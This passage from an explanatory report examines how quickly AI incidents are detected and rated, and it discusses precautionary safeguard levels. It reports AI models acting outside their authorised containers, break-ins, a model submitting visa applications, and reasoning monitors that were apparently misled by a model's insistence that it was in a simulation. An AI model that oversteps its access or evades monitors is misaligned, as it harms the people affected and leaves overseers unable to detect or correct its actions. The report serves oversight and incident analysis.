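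| Early Opus 4.6 break-in (January) | 182 to 242 days | At most 39 days | Still open |
| November outages | Same day | Same day | About 2 days after the last one |

Ranges appear where Anthropic gave only the month of an event. For the April break-in, the third delay ends at the September assessment. The visa applications don't fit the table, but Anthropic published its report on 9 October, so detecting the first application and notifying the department took at most 161 days in total.

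Most of the time went to detection, which took 72 of the 86 days in the police tip case and about two-thirds of the total in the April break-in. Neither rating rule can shorten that delay, because nobody can rate an event before someone notices it. Millions of customers notice an outage, but a company may never notice that an agent has copied a few hundred rows from its database.

Late detection can also let an incident repeat. Nineteen of the 20 visa applications came about three months after the first. If someone had spotted the first in May and fixed the tests, the department might never have received the rest.

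The evidence for the three break-ins in the July report was already in Anthropic's own transcripts. Staff started looking after another company's disclosure and found it in one day. A company can use worst-case reasoning before it has an incident to rate, by asking after each incident elsewhere whether the same thing could have happened on its own systems. If a search takes a day, even a small chance of finding a break-in would justify it.

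One search may not find every incident. The July review missed the January incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

Automatic monitoring should shorten the delay, but it can miss incidents. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch this kind of behaviour reliably. It also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the four, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too.

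Late classification is a different problem, and the choice of rule does affect it. One example is the 41 days between Anthropic's July report and its September assessment, although in that case the explanation came late, not the level of harm. Another is the nine days before Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police. Under the worst-case rule, a possible Level 2 event would have been a reason to call them on the first day.

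All these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually found. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question and that the company had not released the logs he requested. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the published cases are most of the total or a small part of it.

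### Rating a model before anything has happened

Developers also apply something like the worst-case rule to models that have harmed nobody. They rate what a model might enable people to do, then choose safeguards to match. These ratings test how well the rule works when there is no confirmed harm to rate, though they are not ratings of incidents.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards when it launched Claude Opus 4. These standards include stronger internal security to make the model's weights harder to steal. In *Claude 4 You*, the commentator thezvi praised the company for acting without waiting for a "smoking gun", and argued that a developer that might need such protection soon needs it now. That is a good argument when safeguards take months to build, because a company that waits for proof before starting will be months late.

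The argument could also justify the highest safeguards for every model. Anthropic avoided this at the time by releasing the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard, according to its system card for the two models. A precautionary rating is still informative as long as some models don't get it.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out that its models had "Critical" cyber capability. Under a rule based on what a company can't rule out, missing evidence leads to a higher rating, much as analysts rate a software flaw higher when the vendor withholds its details. As models improve, developers will be able to rule out fewer dangers, so such ratings will tend to rise and stay high, though some of that rise will be accurate.

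If later tests found "Critical" capability only in OpenAI's next models, the August warning would have come one generation early, but it would still be far more useful than a warning that came a generation late.

Precaution can cut users off from AI models. In June 2026, the US government banned foreign use of Anthropic's newest models over fears that people would use them for hacking, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. The OECD's incident monitor, whose labels are not the organisation's official views, classes this as a hazard in its entry *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026).

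Customers still had a working model under ASL-3, but the June decision took a model away from all of them. Under the cost–loss rule, justifying the June decision therefore required a much higher probability of serious harm, or a much worse harm. The label "hazard" doesn't specify the probability or size of the feared harm.
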